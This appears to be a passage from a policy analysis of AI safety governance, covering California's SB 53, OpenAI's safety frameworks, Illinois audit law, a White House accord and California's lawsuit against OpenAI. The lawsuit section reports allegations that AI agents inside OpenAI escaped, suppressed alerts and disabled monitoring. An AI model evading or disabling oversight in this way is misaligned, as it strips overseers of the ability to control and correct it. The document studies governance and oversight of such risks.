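California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to have these duties, and much less for the biggest ones. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Executives could treat California's fine as a business expense, but the embarrassment of a public case may worry them more.

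The whistleblower rules are narrower than many summaries suggest, covering only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator who tests whether a model could escape its controls should qualify, but a product engineer who notices the same danger probably does not, and neither does a contractor. An employee like Devin Kim, the xAI engineer who says the company fired him before a planned presentation on safety, might therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report legal violations, but a dangerous decision about a model may not break any law.

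The law also protects only certain reports, made to certain people. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the Act. "Catastrophic" means that a single event contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside assessors are not included, so the law does little to protect an employee whose company punishes them for talking to an organisation such as METR.

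Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for these concerns, which is more useful from day to day. The company has to send monthly updates to anyone who reports one, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This lets an evaluator without an executive sponsor reach the board. The channel would become a formality if the company only ever replied that it was looking into the matter, but the directors would still have received the original concern.

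### A narrower framework for the regulators

Legal requirements can lead a company to promise less. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework when it wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. The campaign Not For Private Gain compared the two and called the newer one "watered-down", finding that it omits the duty to stop developing a Critical model until suitable safeguards are in place. The newer framework also applies mainly to models released outside the company and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. It does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold.

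The penalties under SB 53 apply to the framework that a company adopts to comply with the law. OpenAI therefore has a legal reason to follow the narrower rules in its compliance framework, while the stricter rules in its Preparedness Framework depend more on its leaders' willingness to follow them. If an evaluator cites the Preparedness Framework in a dispute with an executive, the executive may reply that it is company policy, not law.

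A lawyer could defend the difference, since companies often set internal goals above the legal minimum and would set fewer if each one exposed them to a fine. OpenAI also applied the stricter framework to Astra in August. But in a quiet period, managers looking for rules to relax would probably start with the ones no regulator enforces.

The Preparedness Framework shows how a voluntary rule can become outdated. It calls for a review at least once a year, yet Not For Private Gain noted in September that the text was 17 months old and still did not reflect the company's new structure. OpenAI may have reviewed the text and left it unchanged. By then the company had also promised to rewrite it, but it made that promise only after the attack.

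Published frameworks at least give outsiders something to check a company's conduct against. Some critics claimed that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 violated California's AI safety law. The claim may be wrong, but they could make it without waiting for the model to harm anyone.

### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois will go further than California by requiring independent audits under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

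The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits, endorsed the bill. Its leader, Miles Brundage, advised OpenAI from the inside as head of its AGI Readiness team until he resigned in 2024. His departure may have deprived OpenAI's safety staff of an ally inside the company but later helped them from outside, through his support for a law that will apply to several companies.

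In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave, because risk also comes from governance and from models that the company never releases. The auditors would interview staff and see records of decisions and of how the company divides its computing power. These records could show whether a safety team's objections change anything. Several of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they may gain from more auditing, but they also know what companies have refused to show them.

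Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, ranging from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out significant deception by the company. The highest level is not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at the first level and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. They also propose regular, thorough reviews of slow-changing matters such as safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. The regular reviews would probably matter most to safety staff in a quiet period.

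*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". In Illinois, that risk will depend on what auditors have to check. If they only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, a company with vague rules will pass more easily than one with demanding rules. Safety staff might then find the company's lawyers arguing for vaguer rules. Each company will also choose its own auditor, and may prefer one that finds little. The paper recommends standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and an official body to oversee the auditors.

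Companies may also learn to prepare for an auditor's tests without making their models safer. Keeping the test prompts hidden from a company stops it from training a model to answer them. Google DeepMind staff wrote that Google could not see the evaluator's prompts in a pilot described by MINT Research.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That month, the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* described commitments on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

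The accord has already affected how OpenAI explains its decisions. According to ITPro, the company said its embedded assessments supported its commitments under the accord. thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access when it said this. Because the accord asks only for independent assessments, a company can meet that commitment while giving assessors much less access than Altman had offered.

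The accord may be most useful to safety staff at companies with little oversight. OpenAI already had a board-level safety committee, so promising to have one changes little there. xAI had only a tiny safety team for most of 2025, and an auditor who needed test results would give the company a reason to employ people to produce them.

The accord applies even without an incident, but its force depends on politicians' attention. A president who publicly asks six executives about their auditors every year could influence them a lot. If the White House moves on to another subject, which is most likely in a quiet period, executives will have little to fear from ignoring the accord.

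### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the day the company announced its assessors. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and developed dangerous models without adequate monitoring. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and continued its tests despite signs that agents had escaped. The case relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. No court has ruled on the allegations.

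Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office.

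The two sides disagree about that cooperation. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The complaint alleges that the company answered with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

The lawsuit would probably not exist without the Hugging Face attack, so it doesn't show how to prevent a first serious incident. But a large case can take years, and OpenAI's executives will have to think about the attack for as long as the case continues. That could help safety staff during what might otherwise be a quiet period. If a court ordered OpenAI to maintain a particular kind of monitoring, managers could not remove it to save computing power, no matter who was in charge of safety by then.

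Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. SB 53 lets safety employees report to the attorney general, among others, so OpenAI's evaluators have some legal protection if they respond with evidence of a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act.

The case could also make OpenAI's safety staff less open. Bonta cites the company's own report that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Safety researchers presumably helped produce both. OpenAI's lawyers now have a reason to read such work before publication and to want employees to discuss the worst findings in person. Evaluators who can't put their objections in writing will find it harder to prove later that they raised them. A court or a settlement could reduce this problem by counting a company's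 prompt disclosure of a failure in its favour.
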